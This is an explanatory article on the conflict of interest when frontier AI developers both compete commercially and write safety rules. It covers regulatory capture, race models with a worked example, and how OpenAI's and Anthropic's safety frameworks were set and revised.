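# Conflict of interest when AI developers both compete commercially and set safety rules

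## How a company can be both competitor and rule-maker

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached and sell access to them. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), and Google. They also write many of the rules for AI. They publish safety policies for themselves, lobby over legislation, talk to one another about how fast to develop AI, and decide which outsiders may test their models and on what terms.

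Critics see a conflict of interest when a company both competes in the AI market and sets its safety rules. Defenders reply that nobody else knows the systems well enough to write workable rules. Both can be right, and much of the disagreement arises because people hear "conflict of interest" as an accusation of bad faith.

### What a conflict of interest is

Medicine has a well-developed account of the problem, because doctors who take money from drug companies also run drug trials and write treatment guidelines. The National Academies' 2009 *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the integrity of research.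 The secondary interest is usually money, though it can be career advancement or a favour to a friend. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually influences anyone's judgment. A researcher who owns shares in the company whose drug she is testing has a conflict from the start of the trial, even if her results are sound.

People with a conflict of interest often ask to be judged by their motives or decisions rather than their finances. The National Academies answer that outsiders can hardly ever establish motives, and that trying to would be intrusive. They add that the people affected by a decision usually cannot assess it, and that experts who can may do so only after the damage is done. Both answers apply to AI. A member of the public cannot check whether a developer based a danger threshold on the evidence or on its launch schedule.

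The idea of a conflict of interest is harder to apply to a software company than to a doctor treating a patient, because it is less clear to whom the company has obligations. UBC's *Ethics and Conflict of Interest* points out that pursuing a private interest is not wrong in itself. It becomes a problem when the same person also has official duties that must be exercised objectively. A developer that asks a legislature for lower taxes is pursuing its own interest, and the legislators know that. Its position changes when others rely on its judgment, such as when it decides whether its own model is too dangerous to release or when senators treat its chief executive as an expert on what is technically feasible.

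*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) goes further and argues that developers owe their users a legal duty of loyalty, which a conflict of interest breaches even if no harm follows. The paper is about chatbots and the developer's interest in keeping people engaged, but one of its observations also applies to safety rules. Correcting a system's behaviour does not remove the conflict, because the developer still has the same interest and still makes the next decision. Similarly, a company with a commercial interest in a safety rule can write a good one, but it will still have that interest when it revises the rule.

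Corruption is different from a conflict of interest. Once a gift or a share price has distorted someone's judgment, the National Academies treat the case as misconduct, malpractice or a kickback, which calls for other procedures. A conflict alone calls for a judgment of severity, based on how likely undue influence is and how serious it would be. The likelihood depends on the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The seriousness depends on the value of what is at risk, how many people a decision affects, and to whom the decision-maker answers.

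### The money and the discretion

The conflict is large by the first of those measures. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, raising over $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to CNBC's *Anthropic IPO live updates* (2026). Its shares were due to start trading on the Nasdaq the next day. Its revenue for the nine months to September was $33.24 billion. Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026) gives $16.3 billion for the first six months, so the third quarter brought in more than the first half. OpenAI has postponed its own listing. In September it was seeking $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, Nairametrics reported.

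Anthropic expects to spend at least $265.6 billion on computing in the coming years. According to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*, a single equipment lease accounts for $125.2 billion in rent over five years, or roughly $25 billion a year. A company with costs this high needs each new model to start earning money soon after training ends, but a failed safety test or a new legal requirement can delay its release.

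The National Academies' example of a strong secondary interest is a stake in a small biotechnology firm whose value depends on one clinical trial. A publicly traded AI developer that tests its own next model is in a comparable position, and it also sets the standard for passing. But it has a financial incentive to make the model safe too, because a public disaster would hurt its share price and customers pay for systems they can rely on.

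Frontier developers also have wide discretion. They set rules through four channels, and a public body makes the final decision in only one of them.

- **Their own safety frameworks.** These are published policies stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The company can write and amend them alone.
- **Lobbying and elections.** Developers meet lawmakers, publish proposals and pay for political campaigns. In April 2026, as Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, reported, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman published a blueprint for how the US government should regulate AI.
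- **Agreements with rivals.** OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had discussed pausing development with Anthropic and Google, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*.
- **Control of outside testing.** Companies decide which evaluators to admit and what those evaluators may see. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's own testing centre, told the Associated Press, which wrote the article that the newspaper carried, that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that centre.

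### Capture, and who gains from a rule

Regulatory capture is the bending of public rules or regulators towards the interests of the industry they govern. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, concluding that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Capture does not require bribery. A licensing rule may be worth millions to each of a few established firms and cost each customer pennies, so the firms organise and the customers do not.

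In Stigler's account, firms wanted more regulation, of a kind that kept newcomers out. Later writers widened this idea of regulatory capture. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review separates a narrow sense, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them, from a broad one that covers special-interest influence on any form of state intervention. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which builds partly on Dal Bó, sets two conditions for capture. The policy must go against the public interest, and industry influence on policymakers must have brought it about through a particular mechanism. Under this definition, a law too weak to do its job can count as capture, but a bad law that legislators wrote unaided does not, and neither does a good law that companies lobbied for.

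The right remedy depends on whether companies push for rules that protect them from competitors or for weak rules. Dickinson concludes from Stigler that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to the general law of contract, fraud and negligence, because special statutes end up protecting incumbents. But if AI companies mainly want weak rules or none, that restraint gives them what they want.

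In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money, if the rule burdens its competitors more. They called this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a testing requirement costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.03 per cent of what Anthropic took in over nine months, but half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in annual sales. The start-up raises its prices or gives up, and its customers go elsewhere. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want the law to codify their existing practices, which spares them new spending while competitors have to reach the same level.

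It is disputed whether AI companies actually lobby for such barriers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) maintains that technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely" to do so in recent decades. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 were also doubtful. One reasoned that developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully, but Anthropic's revenue has since made that argument out of date. The other, an economist, thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars anyway. This still weakens the claim that companies use rules to keep out start-ups, but it is less persuasive when the rival is another giant or a developer whose entire business model the rule would forbid.

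Companies that support a rule for commercial reasons usually have allies with other motives. Bruce Yandle, another economist, named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists backed laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws because their legal competitors shut for the day. The Baptists supplied a justification that politicians could repeat in public, and the bootleggers had good reason to help quietly, without the two groups ever having to meet. The bootleggers' profit does not settle whether Sunday closing was a good idea.

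A single AI company can hold both roles, and so can a single employee who fears the technology and owns shares in the company. In an Associated Press article carried by the Los Angeles Times, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said that the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. The same article describes Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who resigned while calling for a pause in development, which is hard to explain as an attempt to gain market share. A think-tank leader in Wei and colleagues' study said that some people in industry sincerely support regulation and that others with more selfish aims can co-opt their positions. Accusations of regulatory capture can also be self-serving, and Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of the companies and investors who make them.

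### Two studies of influence in Washington

Because most influence happens out of sight, Wei and colleagues interviewed people in a position to see it. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with policy experts, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and think-tank researchers in the United States and Europe. They did not invite anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

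| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: meetings, events and lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: funding and shaping research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Status: deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

One think-tank executive worried that when companies announce their own safety frameworks, they essentially set the agenda for regulation, and that these private documents then frame the public rules.

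Most interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, although Stigler's version of capture dominates public argument. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, which makes the first half of the definition hard to apply, because people who disagree about the public interest will disagree about what harms it. The sample was small and partly recruited by convenience, and the counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it influenced a law. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* and see a threat to the rule of law. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of large AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big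 AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Such coverage can show that a tactic exists, but it is a poor guide to how often the tactic works.

Transcripts record the agenda-setting that happens in public. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She grouped passages of a few lines each into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies build it to serve American values.

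Her best example is about AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Altman hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer but said current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Her evidence on inevitability is weaker. She pairs a senator with an executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA who also said that the genie was out of the bottle, but the senator said it at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so the senator cannot have picked it up from him there. The $14 quadrillion estimate of AI's value that she quotes came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a call to pause AI development.

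Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her own list labels eight of the 21 as solely industry. Including those with mixed labels raises the count to 11, and adding former employees raises it to 13. Several of those eight ran small firms working on synthetic media and deepfakes, and only Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei led companies built around frontier models. Senators and executives did talk in the same terms at the hearings, but the hearings cannot show who persuaded whom or what the senators would have believed otherwise.

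### The case for letting companies in

The strongest defence of the companies' role is that governments know too little about AI to write good rules alone. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Chalfant that governments are so far behind that they often do not know what questions to ask. Only developers know which abilities appear unexpectedly in training, which tests detect them and which fixes last. Rules written without that knowledge would at best be ineffective and could do harm. Nathan Leamer, whose group Build American AI is affiliated with a political fund that backs the industry, made the same case more bluntly, warning of "ignorant policy".

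Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, argued that governments should collect as much information from companies as they can but keep companies as the subjects of regulation "rather than its author". A legislature can compel disclosure and take testimony under oath, then draft the rules itself.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and information requests about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. This is evidence against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least in written comments. It also gives some reason to doubt that regulators depend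 on industry for their evidence, though the study counted citations, and developers would seldom cite what they know from their own training runs.

Hauser's reply is weakest on Chilukuri's strongest point, that officials know less than the companies they regulate. Officials can demand answers only to questions that someone has thought to ask, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies that withhold information or could deliberately delay inquiries. That gap is a reason to employ officials with the skills to work at a frontier developer, so Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society. Chilukuri also wants to narrow the gap, but he expects this to take time and thinks governments must regulate before it closes. Until then, governments will need the companies' engineers to explain what a test can detect, but that is different from letting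 the companies decide what result should stop a release.

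## Two explanations of what the companies do: seeking power and seeking victory

A developer that decides which test results should stop a release will eventually have to choose between its own rule and its launch date. The National Academies warn that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and a company with thousands of employees has no single motive. But outsiders can observe what the company chooses and ask which explanation would have predicted it.

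One explanation is that the companies follow power-seeking logic, in which a firm chooses whatever preserves or increases its means (its capital, computing power, customers and influence over rules), regardless of what it later uses them for. Another is that they follow victory-seeking logic, in which a firm chooses whatever raises its chance of reaching a particular goal first, even if this uses up its money, reputation or influence. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Both are working definitions. AI researchers also use "power-seeking" for software that gathers resources or resists shutdown, but here the word describes companies.

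A company may also act from sincere concern for the public, accepting less power and a worse chance of winning to make people safer. A fair test has to include this third explanation.

The three kinds of firm would use a new data centre differently. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that a developer can use its chips to serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, and that a chip in use for one of these is not available for the others. A power-seeking firm gives the new chips to paying customers unless it expects research to earn more later. A victory-seeking firm uses them for research even if customers leave. A firm that puts the public first gives more of them to safety, or trains more slowly. In practice the uses support one another, because customers' money pays for the next data centre, and a firm that wants to win needs enough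 money to keep competing.

### Safety measures that last while they are cheap

In 2026, people who work on AI safety argued over the pessimistic claim that developers weaken or drop any safety measure that seriously gets in the way of building more capable models. The claim covers everything at a company that goes by the name of safety, including its research teams, published policies, careful tone before legislators and employees' belief that they are doing good. On this view, all of these still affect what the company does from day to day.

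"Cheap" here is relative to the company's size. One per cent of what Anthropic took in over the first nine months of 2026 is about $330 million, which would pay for a great deal of safety research without delaying any model. So a large safety budget does not count against the claim.

The claim that the companies seek power can be true even if nobody is lying and the chief executive believes in the company's mission. Employees who can find a good reason for each compromise stay, and those who cannot resign or lose their jobs. Investors fund companies that grow. A developer that refused to compromise would fall behind and stop being a frontier developer, leaving only companies that compromised. In this version of the explanation, selection produces power-seeking behaviour even if no individual wants power.

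The evidence is suggestive at best. OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems smarter than people, but broke that promise. Many safety researchers have left OpenAI, and Anthropic has loosened its own safety framework. But engineers change jobs often, and OpenAI had high turnover among other staff too. Breaking the promise also probably hurt OpenAI's reputation more than keeping the chips helped it, so a company that cared only about its means should have promised less or kept its word. The turmoil after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023 may explain the broken promise better than any strategy does.

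Much of the dispute is about which concessions to safety developers find hardest to make. Defenders of safety work inside the companies reply that developers mind delay more than giving up resources. Research staff grumble if a safety team takes 5 per cent of the chips, but they object far more if a safety review pushes back a launch. Safety researchers can therefore get a large budget and do useful work if they mostly leave the schedule alone. Sceptics answer that a company would fund exactly this kind of safety programme, one that never delays a launch, to protect its image.

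Both sides therefore largely agree that the companies will fund safety research but delay their models little. They disagree about how much the research is worth, and the defenders have a fair point that 5 per cent of a frontier developer's computing power can produce real findings. But the central promise of a safety framework is to hold a model back until protections are ready. Because the defenders also expect little delay, they concede most of what the sceptics claim about that promise.

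Another reply is that power comes in different forms that nobody can rank. A company can court governments or consumers, and it can charge for its models or give them away to gain influence. Because nobody can tell which choice brings more power, the founders can choose according to their values. Two power-seeking companies may then behave quite differently, in ways that may matter to the public. This makes the claim that companies seek power less useful for predicting particular decisions, but it lets founders follow their values only where the company gives up little by doing so.

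The claim may also apply to every powerful organisation. Banks and oil companies, too, keep up their good works while doing so requires little sacrifice. If so, the claim is a reason to treat AI developers' voluntary promises with the same caution as anyone else's, but not a reason to think AI developers are worse than other large companies.

A harder problem is deciding what would count as evidence against the claim. The obvious candidate is a company giving up something large for safety and getting neither publicity nor a better product in return. Even believers in the claim thought that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 might be such a case. Others replied that defying a government is also a way of seeking power. If giving in and refusing both count as power-seeking, the claim predicts nothing. It can be tested only if someone says in advance what would change their mind, such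 as Anthropic losing the government's business at great cost and remaining at the frontier.

One participant proposed testing instead whether a company supports a law that binds it to its own voluntary commitments. This test is weaker than it looks because such a law can burden the company's rivals more than the company itself.

### Why firms race

A company that seeks victory acts on a belief about who should win. *The Race to AGI*, by ControlAI, describes the companies as largely run by utopians who expect AGI to bring about their ideal world, fear that the "wrong" people will build it, and cut corners to get there first. ControlAI campaigns against the development of AI more capable than people, so its description of the companies' beliefs comes from an opponent. ControlAI also accuses the companies of capturing regulation, which would fit power-seeking just as well.

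A developer with a sincere concern for the public can reach the same decision. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 30 per cent if a rival won and 20 per cent if the developer won. Entering the race gives the safer developer a chance of winning, but it also speeds the race up. If the extra speed adds five percentage points to both risks and the developer wins half the time, the overall risk is 30 per cent, the same as if it had stayed out. The argument for entering therefore depends on how much safer the developer is than its rival and how much its entry speeds up the race, and the developer has every reason to estimate both in its own favour.

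Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model such a race mathematically in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down, which reduces its chance of reaching AGI first. Firms place enormous value on being first, and a catastrophe caused by any firm harms them all.

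In this model, adding firms makes the race more dangerous. With the industry's total resources held fixed, a more fragmented industry puts more of them into speed and less into safety. Below a critical number of firms, each expects to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

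This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. It also explains why a firm with no special concern for the public might ask for regulation. If a limit applies to every firm, each can be more careful without fear of falling behind. Bueno de Mesquita also concluded that a company can call for rules on its whole industry without acting purely out of public spirit. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes appeals the company made in September 2026 that a purely selfish competitor could also have made.

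The assumption that cautious firms fall behind has some support. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It also finds limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long run. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race may be incompatible with safety. They know the pressure firsthand, but they also have an interest in describing their choices as forced.

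### A worked example

An example much simpler than the researchers' own model shows the incentives. Each of n equal firms puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. If it wins, it causes a catastrophe with probability x. A firm gets V if it wins safely and nothing otherwise.

Write R for the combined speed of a firm's rivals. The firm's expected payoff is then

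x / (x + R) × (1 − x) × V

The chance of winning, x / (x + R), rises as the firm speeds up. The chance that a win is safe, 1 − x, falls. The firm does best at the point where a little more speed would gain as much from winning as it loses in safety, which happens when (1 − 2x)(x + R) = x(1 − x). Because the firms are equal, R is (n − 1)x, and the condition reduces to

x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

Each firm puts a third of its resources into speed when there are two firms and two-fifths when there are three, and the share approaches a half as the number of firms grows. A lone firm would go as slowly as it could, since it wins at any speed. With n firms, each firm's payoff is V / (2n − 1), so extra competitors make the race less rewarding as well as riskier.

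| Situation | Payoff to each firm | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms race | 0.33V | 33% |
| Two firms under a shared cap of 0.1 | 0.45V | 10% |
| One of two firms slows to 0.1 alone | 0.21V (its rival gets 0.51V) | 28% |
| Three firms race | 0.20V | 40% |
| Three firms under a shared cap of 0.1 | 0.30V | 10% |
| A costly rule drives out the third firm | 0.31V for each remaining firm | 33% |

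Two racing firms would both gain from a shared cap on speed, but a firm that slows to the same level alone loses more than a third of its payoff and barely reduces the risk. Someone also has to enforce the cap, because if one firm keeps its speed at 0.1, its rival does best by speeding up to about 0.23, which raises the rival's payoff from 0.45V to 0.54V.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals then slow down too. In the example, if one of the two firms commits to a speed of 0.28 before its rival chooses, the rival slows from 0.33 to 0.32, and the committed firm earns 0.337V instead of 0.333V. If it commits to 0.1 instead, it earns only 0.27V. A selfish firm could therefore have a mild reason to publish a safety framework and keep to it.

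Now suppose that three firms are racing and the government introduces a testing rule. Complying costs each of the two incumbents only 0.02V, since they already do most of the tests. It costs the newest firm 0.25V, which is more than the 0.20V it expected to earn, so it leaves. Each incumbent's payoff, net of compliance costs, rises from 0.20V to 0.31V. This is an example of raising rivals' costs, but the rule also protects the public, because the risk of catastrophe falls from 40 to 33 per cent.

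A shared cap of 0.1 on all three firms would protect the public better. It would cut the risk to 10 per cent, and each firm would earn 0.30V. But the incumbents do slightly better under the rule that drives out the newcomer, so if lawmakers ask them which rule to adopt, they have a reason to recommend that one, even though it leaves the risk more than three times as high. They can also truthfully say that it makes the race safer.

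Firms in this example can also race at a loss. Suppose that every firm loses 2V in a catastrophe, whichever firm causes it. Three firms then slow down to about 0.18 each, but each still expects to lose 0.09V. If one quits, the other two slow to about 0.14, and the one that quit expects to lose 0.29V, because it still faces the risk of catastrophe and can no longer win the prize. Each firm therefore stays in the race, although all three would be better off if nobody raced. With only two firms, the expected payoff stays positive however large the loss from a catastrophe is, which matches the critical number of firms in the researchers' model.

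### What the race models leave out

The finding that more firms mean more danger depends on how a catastrophe happens. Polborn, one of the three researchers, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). There, a lone developer is still the safest, but two competitors are the most reckless, and adding more competitors makes the race safer.

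In the worked example, a reckless firm does harm only if it wins. With many rivals it seldom wins, so it worries less about its own recklessness. In Polborn's earlier model, every firm deploys its technology, and the least restrained one can destroy them all even if it loses the contest. More rivals do not reduce that danger, but they make a small loosening of safety less likely to decide who wins. The gain from loosening is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of firms, so it falls from 1/4 with two firms to 2/9 with three and 3/16 with four. The result holds when firms value the prize much less than they fear the catastrophe.

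The testing rule that drove out the third firm made the race safer in the worked example, but under the assumptions of Polborn's earlier model, going from three firms to two could make it more dangerous. The incumbents would benefit from having one fewer rival in either case, so their support for the rule is not evidence for either model. Choosing between the models would require finding out whether the danger comes mainly from the winner or from any careless developer.

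In Polborn's earlier model, motives are also hard to infer from conduct, because cautious and reckless firms behave identically. All firms end up with equally loose restrictions, and the firm that values winning most determines how loose they are. A more careful firm that held back on its own would reduce its chance of winning without making the catastrophe less likely, because the risk depends on the least careful firm.

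Gan's model separates two reasons why firms race. Each firm wants to beat its rivals to the prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 per cent. Removing the contest for the prize before the second reason closes over 90 per cent of the gap between racing and the common limit. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. That share falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

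These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the contest until the model's developers put half of their computing power into research. If the transition takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes them put in half. A more robust finding is that requiring more safety work has a different effect from limiting speed. If every developer must raise the safety share of its computing power from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 per cent, because each developer still gains from going faster.

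*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a harsher result. It treats deploying AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or later. Uncertainty normally makes waiting worthwhile, but when the winner takes nearly everything, fear of a rival removes the benefit of waiting. In part of the model, the size of the catastrophic risk has no effect on the decision. The paper still finds a remedy in private liability, if lawmakers design it so that a firm faces the cost before it deploys.

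Much of this assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, which is not true of the market in 2026, where OpenAI and Anthropic both attract huge investment. Companies that expect to prosper in second place have less reason to gamble. The basic worked example also treats a rival's safe win and a worldwide disaster as equally worthless to the loser. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) allows for firms that would prefer a competitor's win to a disaster, for instance because the disaster would wreck the economy they depend on. Adding the loss of 2V had this kind of effect, cutting the speed of three firms from 0.40 to 0.18.

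The example leaves out factors that push in both directions. Real firms are unequal, and they compete repeatedly, so they can reward or punish one another's conduct. Safety sometimes helps sales, and laws can fail because they are poorly enforced. Most importantly, the cap in the example is imposed from outside, whereas real developers help decide whether there is a cap, how high it is and who checks compliance.

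Gan's common limit also leaves out the public, because it maximises the developers' joint payoff without counting consumers' gains or everyone else's losses. A limit that suits all the companies could still be looser than the public would choose, since most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no share in the prize. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds, in a model with two firms, that agreeing to slow down is easier if the firms give weight to the losses to others.

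The models don't depend on why a firm values winning. V could be a monopoly profit, political influence or a founder's hope of curing disease. The equations are the same for each, so a power-seeking company would run the same race if it expected victory to bring the most power. To tell the explanations apart, an observer needs cases in which a choice would increase the firm's means but reduce its chance of winning, or the reverse.

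### What each logic predicts

Five situations offer some prospect of telling the explanations apart.

| Situation | Power-seeking | Victory-seeking | Concern for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint costs lead time | Keeps the restraint only if the goodwill is worth more than the lost business | Drops it unless rivals slow down too | Keeps it unless a more reckless rival would take the lead |
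| A rule binds everyone | Supports it if compliance is cheap and the firm keeps its influence | Supports it if it holds rivals back at least as much | Supports it if it lowers the risk |
| A rule burdens rivals more | Supports it, above all against rivals for its customers | Supports it, above all against the closest rival in the race | Supports it only if those rivals are more dangerous |
| The firm's lead is secure | Keeps expanding | Can slow down to make success safer | Slows down if that lowers the risk |
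| A principle costs it a powerful customer | Gives way unless refusing wins more business or influence elsewhere | Gives way if it needs that customer's money or permission to win | Refuses |

Support for a rule that binds everyone is almost no evidence of motive, because all three explanations predict it under ordinary conditions. The details of the rules a company will accept are better evidence. A company that only wants its rivals held back should accept a strict rule with an independent enforcer, as long as the rule does hold them back. A company that wants to keep its influence should prefer a rule it can help interpret and amend. A company concerned for the public should accept a version that burdens it more than its competitors if that version works better.

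A company's support for rules that burden its rivals more does little to distinguish the two explanations. Seeking power and seeking victory both predict that support, and they differ only in which rivals the company would want to burden. A company selling office software might want to burden another seller of office software, while a company focused on AGI would care more about a research group with few customers and a strong model. In the 2026 market, these are often the same competitor. If a company is concerned for the public, its support should depend on evidence that the rival is more dangerous, but any company will say it has such evidence.

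A power-seeking firm and a victory-seeking firm will usually both abandon restraint when it reduces their lead over rivals. A sincerely worried firm may do so too, if it thinks a worse developer would otherwise take its place. All three could therefore write a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax a safety commitment because a rival has not made or kept a similar one. The clause's wording may still help indicate a firm's motive. A clause that requires evidence that the rival is ahead, and limits how far the developer may relax its own standard, fits concern for the public better than one that leaves the decision entirely to the company.

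Power-seeking and victory-seeking are easiest to tell apart when a firm has a secure lead. A firm that wants only to arrive first can give up some of its lead to work on safety, while a firm that wants more power has no natural point at which to stop. But leads are rarely secure for long. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the player behind sprints to catch up. A leader that expects this will not feel secure, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the leader's own account of how far ahead it is.

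Losing a powerful customer over a principle is the best test of a company's concern for the public, because the company gives up both money and influence. But a refusal can also win other customers, attract staff or impress regulators, so the test depends on what the company expected when it decided. A company that expected a heavy loss made a sacrifice even if it later earned the same profit as one that refused because it foresaw good publicity. Developers' expectations matter in the same way for the pauses in training they announced in 2026. Internal forecasts and board papers from before a decision would be better evidence of those expectations than the share price after it, but companies seldom publish them.

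## Safety frameworks that developers write for themselves

Companies publish their safety frameworks, though they seldom publish their board papers. Anthropic keeps every version of its framework online with a list of changes, so outsiders can see when a promise changed and what the company knew about its models at the time.

### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's framework follows a typical sequence.

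1. The company chooses a dangerous ability and sets a threshold for it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" biological capability if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.
2. Staff test the model before release, using a version that seldom refuses dangerous requests. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The group can ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies.
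3. A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards. At the High level, OpenAI must have them in place before release. At the "Critical" level above it, OpenAI also needs them while it is still developing the model.
4. The group recommends whether to release the model, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

Every step involves judgment. OpenAI sets some test scores in advance as warning signs, but the group weighs them against all the other evidence. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI gives no figure for how small the remaining risk must be. The group may consult outside experts but does not have to.

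Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust cannot veto changes, and the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

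### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models and protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities advanced faster than the company's safety procedures. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

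Anthropic had already loosened some details of its policy. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had missed the old deadline by three days and says that the longer interval avoids rushed tests. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 protections, it stopped requiring them to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect that threat.

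These reasons are plausible, and Anthropic also added thresholds in the same period, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. But each of the three changes made the policy easier to comply with, and Anthropic, which had to comply with it, approved them.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the research thresholds, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy.

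### What replaced the promise

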